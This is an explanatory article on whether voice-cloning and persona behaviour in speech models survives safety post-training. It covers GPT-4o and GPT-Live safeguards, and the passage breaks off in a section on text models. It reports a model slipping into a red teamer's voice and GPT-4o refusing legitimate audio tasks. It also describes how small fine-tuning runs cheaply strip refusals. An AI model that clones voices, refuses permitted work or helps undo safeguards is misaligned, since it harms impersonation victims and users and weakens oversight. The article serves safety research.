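# How much of a speech model's raw behavior survives safety post-training

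## How speech models copy voices and how training suppresses it

A speech model is a neural network that takes in or produces speech, usually by predicting short units of audio one after another. In pre-training, the first of two training phases, the network learns to predict what comes next in a very large collection of recordings. The result is called a base model, and what it does without further training is its raw behavior. Given a few seconds of someone talking, a base model continues in that person's voice and in whatever role the person seemed to be playing. Producing new speech that sounds like a particular person is called voice cloning. The role, apart from the sound of the voice, is called the persona.

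A company that sells a voice assistant does not want it to start speaking in its customers' voices. Developers therefore add safety post-training, which teaches the model to refuse some requests and to keep to one approved character and a few approved voices, called preset voices. Training suppresses a behavior when it makes that behavior rare in normal use, whether or not the model is still capable of it.

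### From sound to tokens

A language model works on sequences of tokens, which are symbols from a fixed vocabulary. A recording is a long list of air-pressure measurements, typically 16,000 or 24,000 a second, which is too many for a model to handle one at a time over a whole conversation. A neural codec is a program that solves this by compressing the audio. Its encoder turns audio into a shorter sequence of tokens, and its decoder turns tokens back into audio.

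*AudioLM* (Borsos, Marinier and colleagues, 2022) set out a recipe that later systems still build on. Its codec turns every 20 milliseconds of sound into one vector, then rounds that vector off in layers, a method called residual vector quantization. The first layer picks the closest match from a codebook of 1,024 entries, and each later layer picks the closest match to the error that remains. Each pick is one token and takes 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At 50 vectors a second, four layers produce 2,000 bits per second, and the full twelve produce 6,000 bits, or 600 tokens, per second.

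Newer codecs represent speech with less data. The codec in Xiaomi's *MiMo-Audio* (2025) passes 200 tokens per second to the language model, which groups them so that its main network takes only 6.25 steps per second. The codec in *Moshi* (2024), a conversational model from the lab Kyutai, runs at 12.5 frames and about 1,100 bits per second.

Once speech is a string of tokens s₁, s₂, …, s_L, the model assigns it a probability one step at a time:

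p(s₁, …, s_L) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(s_L | s₁, …, s_{L−1})

Training adjusts the network to assign high probability to real recordings. To generate speech, the program samples a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the sequence, and predicts again. It then passes the complete sequence to the decoder.

Borsos and colleagues also tested where their system encodes the speaker's voice. The system uses codec tokens together with more abstract tokens from a network that learned to fill in masked stretches of speech. They called the abstract tokens "semantic". Arora, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *On The Landscape of Spoken Language Models*, prefer "phonetic", since these tokens track the sounds of the language more than its meaning.

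In the experiment, Borsos and colleagues kept the phonetic tokens of a real recording and had the model generate new codec tokens for them. The resulting speech preserved most of the words but not the voice. A speech recognizer got 6.0% of the words wrong, compared with 2.5% on the original recordings, and a classifier covering 291 speakers identified the original speaker only 3.2% of the time, where chance is about 0.3%. When the model instead continued from three seconds of both kinds of token, the classifier identified the right speaker 92.6% of the time. The codec tokens therefore carry the voice. Borsos and colleagues report that the voice and the acoustics of the room are mostly in the coarse layers. The phonetic tokens largely carry rhythm and intonation, though that finding is based on listening rather than a measured score.

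The usual yardstick for a copied voice is speaker similarity. A speaker-recognition model turns each recording into a vector, e, called an embedding, and the score is the cosine of the angle between two of them:

similarity(a, b) = (e_a · e_b) / (‖e_a‖ ‖e_b‖)

A score of 1 means the vectors point the same way. Different recognition models score voices on different scales, so a score means little unless the reader also knows the score the same model gives two unrelated speakers.

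Xiaomi used this measure to test how well various codecs preserve a voice. Its own codec scored 0.89 on Chinese recordings and 0.85 on English ones. GLM-4-Voice's tokenizer scored 0.33 and 0.12. It derives its tokens from a speech recognizer and uses about a ninth of the bit rate. The choice of tokens therefore limits copying before any safety training starts, because a model can hardly imitate vocal details that are missing from its input.

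### Three designs

*Text-to-speech models* read text aloud, often using a sample of the voice to imitate. Voice cloning is often their selling point. *MOSS-TTSD* (2026), which generates up to 1,700 seconds of spoken dialogue in one pass, feeds tokens from a reference recording of the speaker directly into its decoder to match the voice more closely.

*Audio models that listen and answer in text* attach a speech encoder to a text language model. They have no voice, so they cannot clone one, but they still refuse requests and have a persona in text. Developers give some of them a voice by adding a text-to-speech module, as *CROSSFEED* (Lin and Lee, 2026) describes, and whether the system can clone voices then depends on that module.

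*Speech-to-speech models* take in speech and produce it within one network. Moshi continuously processes two audio streams, its own and the user's, plus a text stream for its own words. Voice copying needs the most suppression in this design, because every request includes a sample of someone's voice.

### Why prediction leads to copying

Recordings have a regularity so plain that it is easy to overlook: the person speaking now is very probably the person who was speaking a tenth of a second ago. A network that uses the earlier sound to work out the voice, and then predicts more of that voice, will make better predictions than one that does not. Training rewards exactly this. If v stands for the voice, the prediction amounts to

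p(next | past) = Σ_v p(next | v, past) × p(v | past)

At the start of a recording, p(v | past), the probability of each voice given the audio so far, is spread over many voices. After a few seconds it has narrowed to voices very like the one in the recording, so the most likely continuation is in that voice. The model can therefore copy voices without an added cloning feature. The speaker need not be in the training data, because a voice is a combination of traits found in other speakers' recordings.

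*Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023) introduced VALL-E, a text-to-speech model built as a language model over codec tokens. Its prompt consists of the text to be spoken and a short recording of a speaker. The output preserves the speaker's voice and emotion, as well as the recording's acoustic surroundings. Three seconds of recording are enough, according to *Fine-grained Preference Optimization Improves Zero-shot Text-to-Speech* (2025).

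Borsos and colleagues played ten-second clips to ten raters. Half the clips were real speech, and half switched to the model's continuation after three seconds. Across 1,000 ratings, the raters were right 51.2% of the time, which is statistically no different from guessing. The speakers were new to the model. In another experiment, a model trained on codec tokens alone preserved the voice and room acoustics from a four-second prompt, but its words were close to babble. These networks seem to learn to copy a voice more easily than to produce coherent speech.

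The same reasoning applies to personas, with "character" in place of "voice" in the formula. A recording that opens like a sports commentary most likely continues as one, and a recording of a bully most likely continues with bullying. A base model has no default character, so the audio so far selects among the whole range of characters in its training data.

*MiMo-Audio* gives the fullest published account of an untuned model behaving this way. Xiaomi pre-trained the model on more than 100 million hours of audio and tested it before any instruction training. Its continuations kept the speaker's identity and timbre, the tempo and intonation, and the background acoustics. Given the opening of a talk show, it continued the show and added audience cheers at suitable moments. It continued a two-person debate in both voices, with each side keeping its position. Its livestreams and lessons included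 colloquial stumbles, and it continued dialect speech in the same dialect. With sixteen pairs of example recordings in the prompt, the model could also convert a sentence from one speaker's voice to another's. This ability was almost absent until about 0.7 trillion tokens of training, then rose steeply.

Most of this evidence is a page of demonstration clips that Xiaomi chose, so it shows what the base model can do but not how often. The 92.6% figure from AudioLM is firmer evidence for voices, but there is no equivalent figure for personas.

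Another publicly available base model is hertz-dev, an audio-only model for conversation. According to its model card, Standard Intelligence's *Hertz-dev*, it has 8.5 billion parameters and was trained on 20 million hours of audio, with no instruction training. The company's announcement, *hertz dev*, contrasts base models, which predict the distribution of their training data, with models whose makers have used heavy reinforcement learning to "collapse their generation distributions". That term fits what a developer wants from safety training here, which is to reduce the many voices and characters a model could produce to one.

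### What post-training does

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and "supervised" means that the dataset consists of model answers to imitate. The objective is the one from pre-training, next-token prediction, on examples that the developer has picked. For a prompt x and an ideal answer y*, the network minimizes

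−Σ_t log p(y*_t | x, y*_1, …, y*_{t−1})

Preference training often follows, in which the developer supplies pairs of answers, one better and one worse. Direct preference optimization, a common method, trains the model to widen the gap in log-probability between the better and worse answers, relative to the same gap in a frozen copy of the starting model.

In *WavAlign*, Chen, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared how far supervised examples and preference training shift the probabilities of individual tokens in spoken dialogue models. Supervised examples caused large, consistent shifts throughout the answer, while preference training caused small, local ones. The automatic judges that supply preference scores also agreed with people much more about wording than about sound. Chen and colleagues applied preference training only to the text tokens and used supervised examples to keep the sound stable.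 They aimed to improve conversation, not safety, but if the pattern carries over to safety training, a model keeps its preset voice mainly because of supervised examples, and preference training affects what it says more than how it sounds.

Whether fine-tuning suppresses a speech model's abilities or strengthens them depends on what the training examples have in common. *MOSS-TTSD* was fine-tuned on a curated part of its data to make cloning more reliable. Xiaomi's post-training used a library of many voices to widen the model's expressive range.

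Safety training on voices therefore needs examples chosen to narrow the range, and developers have other tools besides:

| Means of suppression | What the developer does | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Preset-voice examples | Fine-tunes on answers spoken only in approved voices | In the weights |
| Trained refusals | Fine-tunes on conversations in which the assistant declines | In the weights |
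| Unlearning | Trains the model so as to remove a specific ability or piece of knowledge | In the weights |
| Output classifier | Runs a separate program that checks each reply and can cut it off | Outside the weights |
| Withheld voice encoder | Keeps back the component that turns a recording into the numbers a model uses to imitate it | Outside the released weights |

A change to a model's weights, its learned parameters, is included in every copy of the model. An output classifier works only where somebody runs it, so it restricts users of a hosted service but does nothing for a model with open weights, which anyone can download and change. If the encoder is withheld, people who download the model never receive it, though the rest of the model may still be able to use its output.

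*Moshi* is the best-documented case of training on preset-voice examples. Kyutai pre-trained the model on 7 million hours of audio with all speakers mixed into one stream. For the final stage, it synthesized more than 20,000 hours of conversation in which the assistant always had the voice of one actor, recorded in over 70 speaking styles, while the user's voice changed from example to example. Such examples train the model to keep the assistant's voice the same whoever is talking. In some of the conversations, the assistant also refused unethical requests.

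To test whether Moshi keeps its own voice, Kyutai generated 100 hours of dialogue between Moshi and a synthetic partner, then compared each of Moshi's segments with an early sample of Moshi's voice and a sample of the partner's. The voice embedding was closer to Moshi's own voice in 98.7% of segments and closer to the partner's in the other 1.3%, or 133 segments. The rate did not worsen as the conversations went on. This is strong evidence that Moshi keeps its own voice in ordinary conversation, but Kyutai did not try to make it copy the partner. Kyutai also did not run the same test on the model before its final training, so the size of the change is unknown.

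Kyutai did test a different raw behavior before and after fine-tuning. Pre-trained models can recite their training data, including the speaker's voice. Given the first three seconds of the most frequent segment in the data, the pre-trained model reproduced the rest in 98.4% of attempts at a typical sampling setting. After fine-tuning for conversation, the segment appeared in none of 1,000 generations. Kyutai cautioned that "fine-tuning could potentially be over-ridden" and also recommended removing duplicates from the training data, which brought the rate to zero without fine-tuning.

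Trained refusals can be just as effective. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) reports that post-training raised the rate at which the model correctly refused to identify a speaker by voice from 83% to 98%. The product also has preset voices and an output classifier, and it is hard to tell from outside which safeguard is responsible for a given behavior. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) reports that GPT-4o got almost nothing right on some audio tasks that other models handled well, because it kept responding with stock apologies, for example when asked to classify the genre of a piece of music. Such a refusal could come from the weights or from a filter, and a low score is very weak evidence of what the network can do.

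### What it means for a behavior to survive

"Survives" can mean at least three things, and they come apart in practice.

One is whether the behavior still occurs in normal use. Kyutai's 1.3% answers that for Moshi and voice copying, and the answer is "rarely".

Another question is whether the network still represents the user's voice internally. Researchers test this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from the network's activations. In *Privacy-Preserving End-to-End Full-Duplex Speech Dialogue Models*, Kuzmin, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to decide whether two recordings played to the published Moshi model came from the same person. Its equal error rate, the error at the setting where false matches and missed matches are equally common, was 6.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. The probe did about as well in the first, middle and last layers. So Moshi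 carries detailed information about the user's voice from its first layer to its last, even though it almost never speaks in that voice.

A probe can be expected to find speaker identity in Moshi, because the model has to process the user's audio and its codec preserves voices by design. When Kuzmin and colleagues probed SALM-Duplex, a similar model whose encoder comes from speech recognition, the error rate was 28.5%, and it fell to 11.2% with a codec-style encoder instead. The result also depends on what the model was trained to do. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) found that speaker identity becomes harder to read in the later layers of a model tuned for speech recognition, and easier in one tuned to identify speakers. But a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it, let alone that the part that produces speech could turn it into a convincing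 copy.

The remaining meaning is how little work brings the behavior back. The work might be fine-tuning, or it might be steering, which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal activations while it runs, without retraining. To compare such interventions across models and measures, it is useful to have a single number for how much returned. The recovered share, R, is the part of the gap between suppressed and reference performance that an intervention closes:

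R = (score after intervention − suppressed score) / (reference score − suppressed score)

In an invented example, a released model is given a stranger's recording and produces speech with a speaker similarity of 0.20 to that stranger. Its base model scores 0.70, and the released model scores 0.60 after some fine-tuning. Then R = (0.60 − 0.20) / (0.70 − 0.20) = 0.8, so the fine-tuning restored four-fifths of the lost similarity. The formula also works for the harmful-answer rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing.

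R depends strongly on the reference model. The natural choice is the same model before suppression, but developers seldom release it, and a substitute, such as a similar model with cloning left in, can change R considerably. When the suppressed and reference scores are close, the denominator is small and noise causes large changes in R. R also doesn't account for the amount of data and computation used, so both should be reported with it. An R of 0.8 after a few minutes of audio is a very different result from the same score after a thousand hours.

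Even when a little fine-tuning produces a high R, it may be unclear whether the fine-tuning uncovered an old ability or taught a new one. To find out, researchers can give the same fine-tuning to a comparable model that never had the ability. If that model ends up cloning voices just as well, the fine-tuning taught the ability, and the result is little evidence of what suppression had left behind.

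## Four views of what suppression achieves

Moshi almost never speaks in its user's voice, yet detailed information about that voice runs through the whole network. People can accept both facts and still disagree about what suppression is worth and how a developer should decide whether to release a model. There are four main views:

1. *The hidden-ability view.* Post-training only hides the behavior, so people should judge a release by what the base model can do.
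2. *The hosted-control view.* Post-training plus checks outside the weights is enough for as long as the developer runs the model.
3. *The removal view.* Developers should remove the ability or leave it out of the release, since hiding it will not last.
4. *The availability view.* One model's safeguards change little when anyone can get a cloning tool for free.

A company can hold more than one of these views. It might trust hosted control for its own app and still judge a model by its hidden abilities before publishing the weights.

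### Judging a release by its base model

The first argument for the hidden-ability view is that safety training makes up little of a model's training. The synthetic conversations that gave Moshi its single voice amounted to about 0.3% of its pre-training hours. Pre-training rewarded voice copying throughout, while the later examples rewarded a different output only during the assistant's turn in a conversation. The training objective doesn't penalize the network for keeping abilities it no longer uses.

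Developers measure how often a behavior occurs in ordinary conversation, but someone who wants a cloned voice need not limit themselves to ordinary conversation. If the weights are open, that person can retrain the model or alter its activations, and can keep trying for years because nobody can recall a downloaded file. Researchers have already restored harmful answers in text models with small amounts of fine-tuning. A low rate of voice copying in normal use therefore doesn't establish what the model would do after someone deliberately modified it.

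OpenAI applied similar reasoning when it tested whether GPT-4o could help someone create a biological threat. It trained a research-only version that answered risky questions without refusing, then randomly assigned experts and novices to work with the internet, the ordinary GPT-4o or the research-only version. Testing a version that doesn't refuse is a sensible precaution if refusals might fail or hide what a model knows. OpenAI reports no equivalent test for voices, in which it would undo the preset-voice training and measure how well the model could imitate a stranger's voice.

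The weakness of this view is that it judges a release against its base model. The base model does not set an upper limit on what the release can do, because fine-tuning can also teach things that pre-training did not. A model that clones voices badly would pass the test, even if an hour of extra training made it good at cloning. A stricter standard would be the most that anyone could get out of the release at a plausible cost, though this is harder to measure and people will disagree about which costs are plausible.

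### Control by whoever runs the model

Supporters of hosted control can grant nearly all of this. Their reply is that a customer of a hosted service sends in audio and gets audio back, without ever touching the weights. The customer cannot steer the model's activations, and can fine-tune it only if the company offers that as a service. Every answer passes through programs that the company controls and can change as soon as somebody finds a gap. If D is the event that the model leaves its approved voice, then

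P(listener hears an unauthorized voice) = P(D) × P(classifier misses it | D)

Post-training makes the model less likely to stray into an unauthorized voice, and an output classifier makes listeners less likely to hear that voice when it does. Neither has to be perfect. If the model strayed in one conversation in 10,000 and the classifier missed one such case in 100, listeners would hear an unauthorized voice in one conversation in a million. If the developer releases the weights, anyone who downloads the model can leave out the classifier, so that listeners hear every lapse, and can then try to make the model stray more often.

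The best evidence for this view is GPT-4o, the speech-to-speech model that OpenAI launched in 2024. In the model's system card, a published account of its risks and tests, OpenAI describes two safeguards against unauthorized voices. The first is in post-training, where the ideal answers in all the audio data used a preset voice. A sample of that voice was included in the system message, which begins each conversation and holds the developer's standing instructions. The second is an output classifier, which runs while the model is speaking and blocks the audio if the speaker does not match the chosen preset.

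The first safeguard is less like suppression than it sounds, because GPT-4o still imitates a recording when it takes its voice from a sample in its instructions. Post-training apparently taught it which recording to imitate, and the product depends on voice imitation, the ability that the hidden-ability view warns about.

OpenAI tested the classifier on clips of other preset voices, clips in which the model had used a voice from the prompt, and various human recordings. Recall, the share of real deviations that the classifier caught, was 1.0 in English and in other languages. Precision, the share of its alarms that were correct, was 0.96 in English and 0.95 in other languages. OpenAI acknowledges that the system cuts off more non-English conversations than necessary.

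It also compared the deployed model with an earlier version on what the model says about other people's voices:

| Test | Early GPT-4o | Deployed GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses to identify a speaker by voice when it should | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Complies with an identification request when it should | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Correctly handles questions about a speaker's traits | 0.60 | 0.84 |

The model should name Abraham Lincoln as the source of the words if a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", but it should decline to identify a celebrity who reads out a random sentence. It should also refuse to guess how intelligent a speaker is, though it may give a hedged answer about a speaker's accent. The model improved both at refusing when it should and at complying when it should, so OpenAI did not simply train it to refuse everything. The deployed model still wrongly refused about one in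 six legitimate identification requests.

The training did not fully prevent voice copying. OpenAI reports "rare instances" in testing of the model unintentionally speaking in the user's voice. In a clip on the company's website, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues the sentence in a voice similar to that of the red teamer, a tester who looks for failures. OpenAI linked some of these cases to short, often inaudible messages, such as those sent when users were in a noisy place or needed to cough. It also noted that spoken conversations contain more cut-off or malformed turns than typed ones.

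Those circumstances fit the account of how base models predict. Post-training examples teach the model what to do after a clear user turn. When the turn is garbled, the model may treat the user's speech as unfinished and continue it in the user's voice, because that is the most likely continuation. OpenAI does not offer this explanation, and a single clip cannot confirm it. If it is right, the raw behavior returned without anyone trying to bring it back.

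### How far the GPT-4o figures go

The early version of GPT-4o in the comparison was probably not a base model. It already refused 83% of the identification requests that it should have refused, and a network trained only on prediction would be unlikely to refuse so consistently. OpenAI calls it "our initial model" and does not say how much post-training it had received. The improvements therefore measure only the later part of the safety work, and it remains unknown how much the raw behavior changed in total before release.

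A larger gap is that all three before-and-after comparisons cover what the model says, and none covers the voice it uses. For voice copying, OpenAI reports the classifier's scores, which give the second factor in the formula above, but describes the first factor only as "rare". Nobody can calculate a recovered share for GPT-4o's voice copying, because there is neither a suppressed score nor a reference score.

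OpenAI also does not give the sample size needed to interpret the perfect recall. If a classifier catches all n deviations in a test, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95% confidence level, which is 1% for 300 deviations and 0.1% for 3,000. The result covers only what OpenAI calls "meaningful" deviations, so it also depends on how the company defined that term. OpenAI does not report a separate score for deliberate attempts to fool the classifier.

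Precision depends on how common deviations are. If half of the test clips were deviations, a precision of 0.96 would mean that the classifier wrongly flagged about 4% of normal clips. If only one clip in 1,000 were a deviation in real use, the same error rate would make about 98% of the classifier's alarms false. OpenAI does not report the mix of clips in its test, so the real figure could be much better. False alarms annoy customers but do not let unauthorized voices through.

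OpenAI ran these tests on its own product, but it also brought in more than 100 outside red teamers, who spoke 45 languages between them and worked on successive versions of the model from March to June 2024. Their work led to several of the quantitative tests and exposed uneven performance across languages in the speaker-matching classifier. Their involvement makes the testing more credible than a purely internal exercise, though the published scores are still OpenAI's own.

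OpenAI concludes that the remaining risk of unauthorized voices is "minimal". It also writes that unintentional voice generation "still exists as a weakness of the model" and that the classifier ends the conversation when it happens. The low risk therefore depends on the whole service, including the classifier. This is good support for hosted control, but it gives no reason to think the GPT-4o weights would be safe to publish.

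### Safeguards on newer voice models

GPT-4o's safeguards mattered long after its launch. The programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026) that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a model of that era until July 2026. OpenAI will remove the older voice options from ChatGPT's settings on December 11, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Sets Dec. 11 Cutoff for ChatGPT's Advanced and Standard Voice* (2026), although video and screen sharing will keep using the Advanced mode for now.

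The replacement is GPT-Live, a family of models that can listen and speak at the same time. Version 1.1 has been available to paying ChatGPT users since October 15 and to outside developers since November, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI向开发者开放GPT-Live-1.1语音模型* (2026).

GPT-Live has nine preset voices in ChatGPT. In *Introducing GPT-Live* (2026), OpenAI promises "safeguards to prevent it from imitating a real person's voice" but does not describe them. Since July 31, supported audio has carried SynthID, an inaudible watermark that lets a checking tool recognize the audio as synthetic. The watermark can help expose a copied voice afterwards, but it does not prevent the copying.

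OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) reports that red teamers began with a version that had no safety training and lacked the outside checks that surround the finished product. They found some areas "policy-compliant by default", such as voice cloning and impersonation.

Taken at face value, this remark counts against the hidden-ability view, since the model apparently did not clone voices even before safety training. But a model without safety training is not necessarily a base model. OpenAI may already have fine-tuned it to converse in preset voices and counted that as product training rather than safety training, in which case its voice copying was already suppressed when the testers used it. The remark cannot settle the question, because OpenAI gives no figures for cloning in this card and does not describe what the testers tried.

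The card reports many scores for what GPT-Live says. On difficult recordings from real users, the share of acceptable answers about illicit behavior rose from 0.74 with the older voice model to 0.97 with GPT-Live-1. The share for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, which OpenAI describes as statistically insignificant. OpenAI built these tests around cases that the older models had handled poorly, which favors the newer ones. GPT-Live can also pass harder work to a separate text model, and the scores include that help, so like the GPT-4o figures they describe the whole service more than the speech model's weights.

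Both OpenAI and Google also sell voice cloning. OpenAI's developer documentation describes custom voices that are made from a recording and work with GPT-Live. Only eligible customers may create them, and each organization can have at most 20. The speaker must also record a fixed statement of consent, and the voice in that statement must match the one in the sample. When OpenAI opened the model to developers in September (*Build more natural voice experiences with GPT-Live-1 in the API*, 2026), those who wanted custom voices had to apply through the sales team.

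Any developer with an account can use a second route, which is to describe a voice in words and have the service create one that fits. This requires no recording or consent statement. OpenAI's rules forbid asking for the voice of a named person, a fictional character or a child. The looser access makes sense because a written description is an imprecise way to copy someone's voice, though OpenAI warns that the voices may not be unique.

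Google has a similar arrangement. An earlier voice model offers 30 preset voices in 24 languages, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API*. For custom voices, Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* documentation includes a consent statement almost identical to OpenAI's. When Google announced Chirp 3 for developers, it restricted use of the model over concerns about misuse, and the head of Google Cloud said the company was still "working through some of these things with our safety team" (Tech Edition, 2025).

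Google has been more cautious about altering real footage. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* states that the model can change what people say in a video, but that Google is restricting this feature while it studies how to offer it responsibly.

These companies are therefore trying to control who uses cloning and on whose voice, while keeping the model able to clone voices. They rely heavily on the consent check. It can establish that two recordings sound like the same person, but a match alone does not prove that the person made them willingly.

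### Removing the ability or leaving it out

Supporters of removal object that hosted controls work only while the company keeps the model on its own servers. The company may later publish the model, or someone may steal the weights. If the network never had the ability, or has truly lost it, no later owner can switch it back on. In the strongest version of this view, developers should act before release because they cannot do so afterwards.

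In Kyutai's work on memorized recordings, fine-tuning and removing duplicates from the training data each stopped the model from reciting them. Removing duplicates has the advantage that it doesn't depend on the model keeping the behavior it learned in its last round of training.

The general ability to copy voices is much harder to leave out. A developer can delete repeated recordings, but a model can learn to continue in a speaker's voice from almost any recording in which someone keeps talking, so there is no small set of dangerous recordings to remove. Developers might instead train a model to forget particular speakers, withhold the voice encoder, or choose tokens that preserve little information about the speaker. Each option has drawbacks. For example, a speech-to-speech model that receives less information about its user's voice will probably also miss some of the tone and emotion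 that make it worth talking to.

OpenAI makes a broader objection in the GPT-4o card. It finds that most effective testing and mitigation happens after pre-training, because filtering data alone "cannot address nuanced and context-specific harms". Voice cloning is a good example, since the same ability can give a voice back to someone who has lost theirs or help a criminal pose as a relative, and filtering cannot remove only the harmful use. But OpenAI can control the context because it runs the model on its own servers. The objection is much weaker for open releases, because a developer who publishes weights lacks that control.

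A company can also withhold a whole model. OpenAI limited Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model, to small trials. Partners had to get explicit approval from the original speaker and tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*. This achieves part of the removal view's goal, since the public never receives the ability. But the model still exists, and its safety depends on the company's control of it.

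### One model among many

On the availability view, the value of suppressing a capability depends on whether people can get it elsewhere. Suppose a developer removes voice cloning completely from a new release. A fraudster who wants to imitate someone's relative will use another program, and the victim will be no better off. On this view, the developer has spent money and given up features for little benefit.

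Many other programs are available, including text-to-speech models built for cloning and public base models such as hertz-dev. Developers also build on one another's weights. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* reports that in January 2026 Nvidia released PersonaPlex, an open-weights model built on Moshi. When several related models are in circulation, a safeguard in one applies only to the people who choose it.

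The argument is strongest where the free alternative is as good as the new model. A tool that reads a script in a cloned voice is far less capable than one that can hold a live telephone conversation in it, with natural pauses and interruptions. A developer whose model is clearly better than the free tools cannot use them to excuse an unsafe release. The argument also creates a collective action problem, because if every developer reasons that others have already released cloning tools, none will hold back and the available tools will keep improving.

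The availability of free voice-cloning programs also has no bearing on accidents. An assistant may suddenly answer in a customer's own voice, as happened to the red teamer in OpenAI's clip, even though the customer never looked for a cloning program. The availability view therefore applies only to deliberate misuse. Even if it is entirely right, a developer still has reason to train a model to keep to its own voice, because doing so can prevent these accidents.

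### Questions that divide the views

Much of the evidence for hidden abilities comes from text models and may not all apply to audio. Refusals seem to carry over well. When OpenAI converted its text safety tests to speech, GPT-4o gave safe answers at nearly the same rate. The paper version of the system card reports 0.95 for text and 0.93 for audio, while OpenAI's website reports 0.99 and 1.0. If spoken refusals largely come from text training, they may well share its weaknesses. OpenAI also saw anecdotal signs that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the safeguards less reliable, a problem text models do not have. Preset voices have no counterpart in text, so text results are a poor guide to how reliably a model keeps to them.

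Whether fine-tuning or steering can restore the suppressed behavior matters most for models with open weights. If a little fine-tuning uncovers most of a base model's cloning ability rather than teaching it again, the hidden-ability view is right about that model. If restoring the ability takes as much work as training it from scratch, suppression has achieved nearly as much as removal. Neither result would matter much for a hosted service whose customers cannot fine-tune or steer the model.

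Removal must also be judged by how hard it is to reverse. If a model has been trained to forget a speaker, or released without its voice encoder, someone may be able to restore what is missing by retraining the model or adding a substitute part. The removal view depends on this being clearly harder than undoing ordinary post-training. Otherwise, developers are giving up useful features for a safeguard that is no more durable.

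Experiments on models alone cannot show whether suppression changes the amount of harm done. A safeguard might fail completely in the laboratory without increasing fraud if criminals already have better tools. Another might be easy for an expert to remove but still prevent many accidents and impulsive misuses. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know which tools people use to impersonate others and what they do when a tool refuses.

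## Why safety training in text models proved shallow

The claim that post-training only hides a behavior rests mostly on evidence from text chat models. Two results from October 2023 started the argument. Both concerned refusals, and both came from fine-tuning models whose makers had put great effort into safety training.

### How little it took

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, worked with two models. Anyone could download the weights of Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat, while customers could fine-tune OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo only through OpenAI's own service. The researchers collected 330 harmful requests covering uses that the two companies prohibit, and had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5. Their harmful-answer rate is the share of answers that received a 5. They measured it before and after fine-tuning on several datasets:

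| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (everyday instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (everyday instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |

The Alpaca and Dolly rows attracted the most attention. Both datasets are ordinary collections of questions and helpful answers, like those a business might use to adapt a chatbot. A customer who trained on them would have had no reason to expect weaker refusals.

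The harmful examples weaken the hosted-control view, because a company that keeps its weights private but sells fine-tuning gives up part of its control. Training on ten of them cost less than $0.20, and OpenAI's screening of customers' training data did not stop the researchers. Ten examples with no harmful content also trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to speak as a completely obedient character, which raised its harmful-answer rate from 0% to 87.3%. When training used 100 harmful examples, mixing in 100 safety examples held the rate to 23.0%, so a provider can limit the damage but not undo it.

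Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023) showed in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B* that even a large model's safety training can be undone. They used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With one graphics processor and less than $200, they cut the 70-billion-parameter model's refusals from 744 of 783 harmful requests (95%) to 5 (0.6%). Its scores on two tests of general ability rose by a hundredth. The model also stopped refusing most requests to infringe copyright, a category missing from the fine-tuning data, so it had not just memorized answers to particular questions.

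The price soon fell further. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports doing the same to a newer 70-billion-parameter model for under $2.50.

The finding that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals has held up too, though some harmless datasets leave them almost unchanged. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data, producing 138 versions. In 84 of them, the harmful-answer rate rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 0.7% to between 34% and 59% after a short LoRA run on general instructions or coding tasks, but it stayed at or below 1.4% after training on school mathematics or medical questions.

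### The first few words

Months of safety training can give way to ten examples, probably because the training can get nearly its whole effect by changing how an answer starts. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the same requests, but to only 2.1% when the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". Pre-training data contain plenty of refusals, so a base model can already continue one.

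To find out whether training had taken this shortcut, they compared each tuned model with its base model token by token. They paired every harmful request x with a harmful answer y written in advance. Both models received the request and the first k − 1 tokens of that answer, and each produced its probabilities for token k. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

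D_k = Σ_w p_tuned(w | x, y_<k) × log [ p_tuned(w | x, y_<k) / p_base(w | x, y_<k) ]

The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary, and D_k is zero when the models agree exactly. Averaging D_k over all the requests gives a curve across token positions, starting at the first token of the answer.

Suppose, for illustration, that at the first token the tuned model puts 99% of its probability on words that open a refusal and the base model puts 10% on them. If we treat all other words as one group, D₁ is about 2.2. If at the thirtieth token the tuned model puts 60% on some group of words and the base model puts 55% on the same group, D₃₀ is about 0.005.

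The real curves for Llama and Gemma models had this shape, high for the first few tokens and much lower afterwards. The arithmetic of a long answer explains why such a model still looks safe in ordinary testing:

p(harmful answer | x) = p(first token | x) × p(the rest | x, first token)

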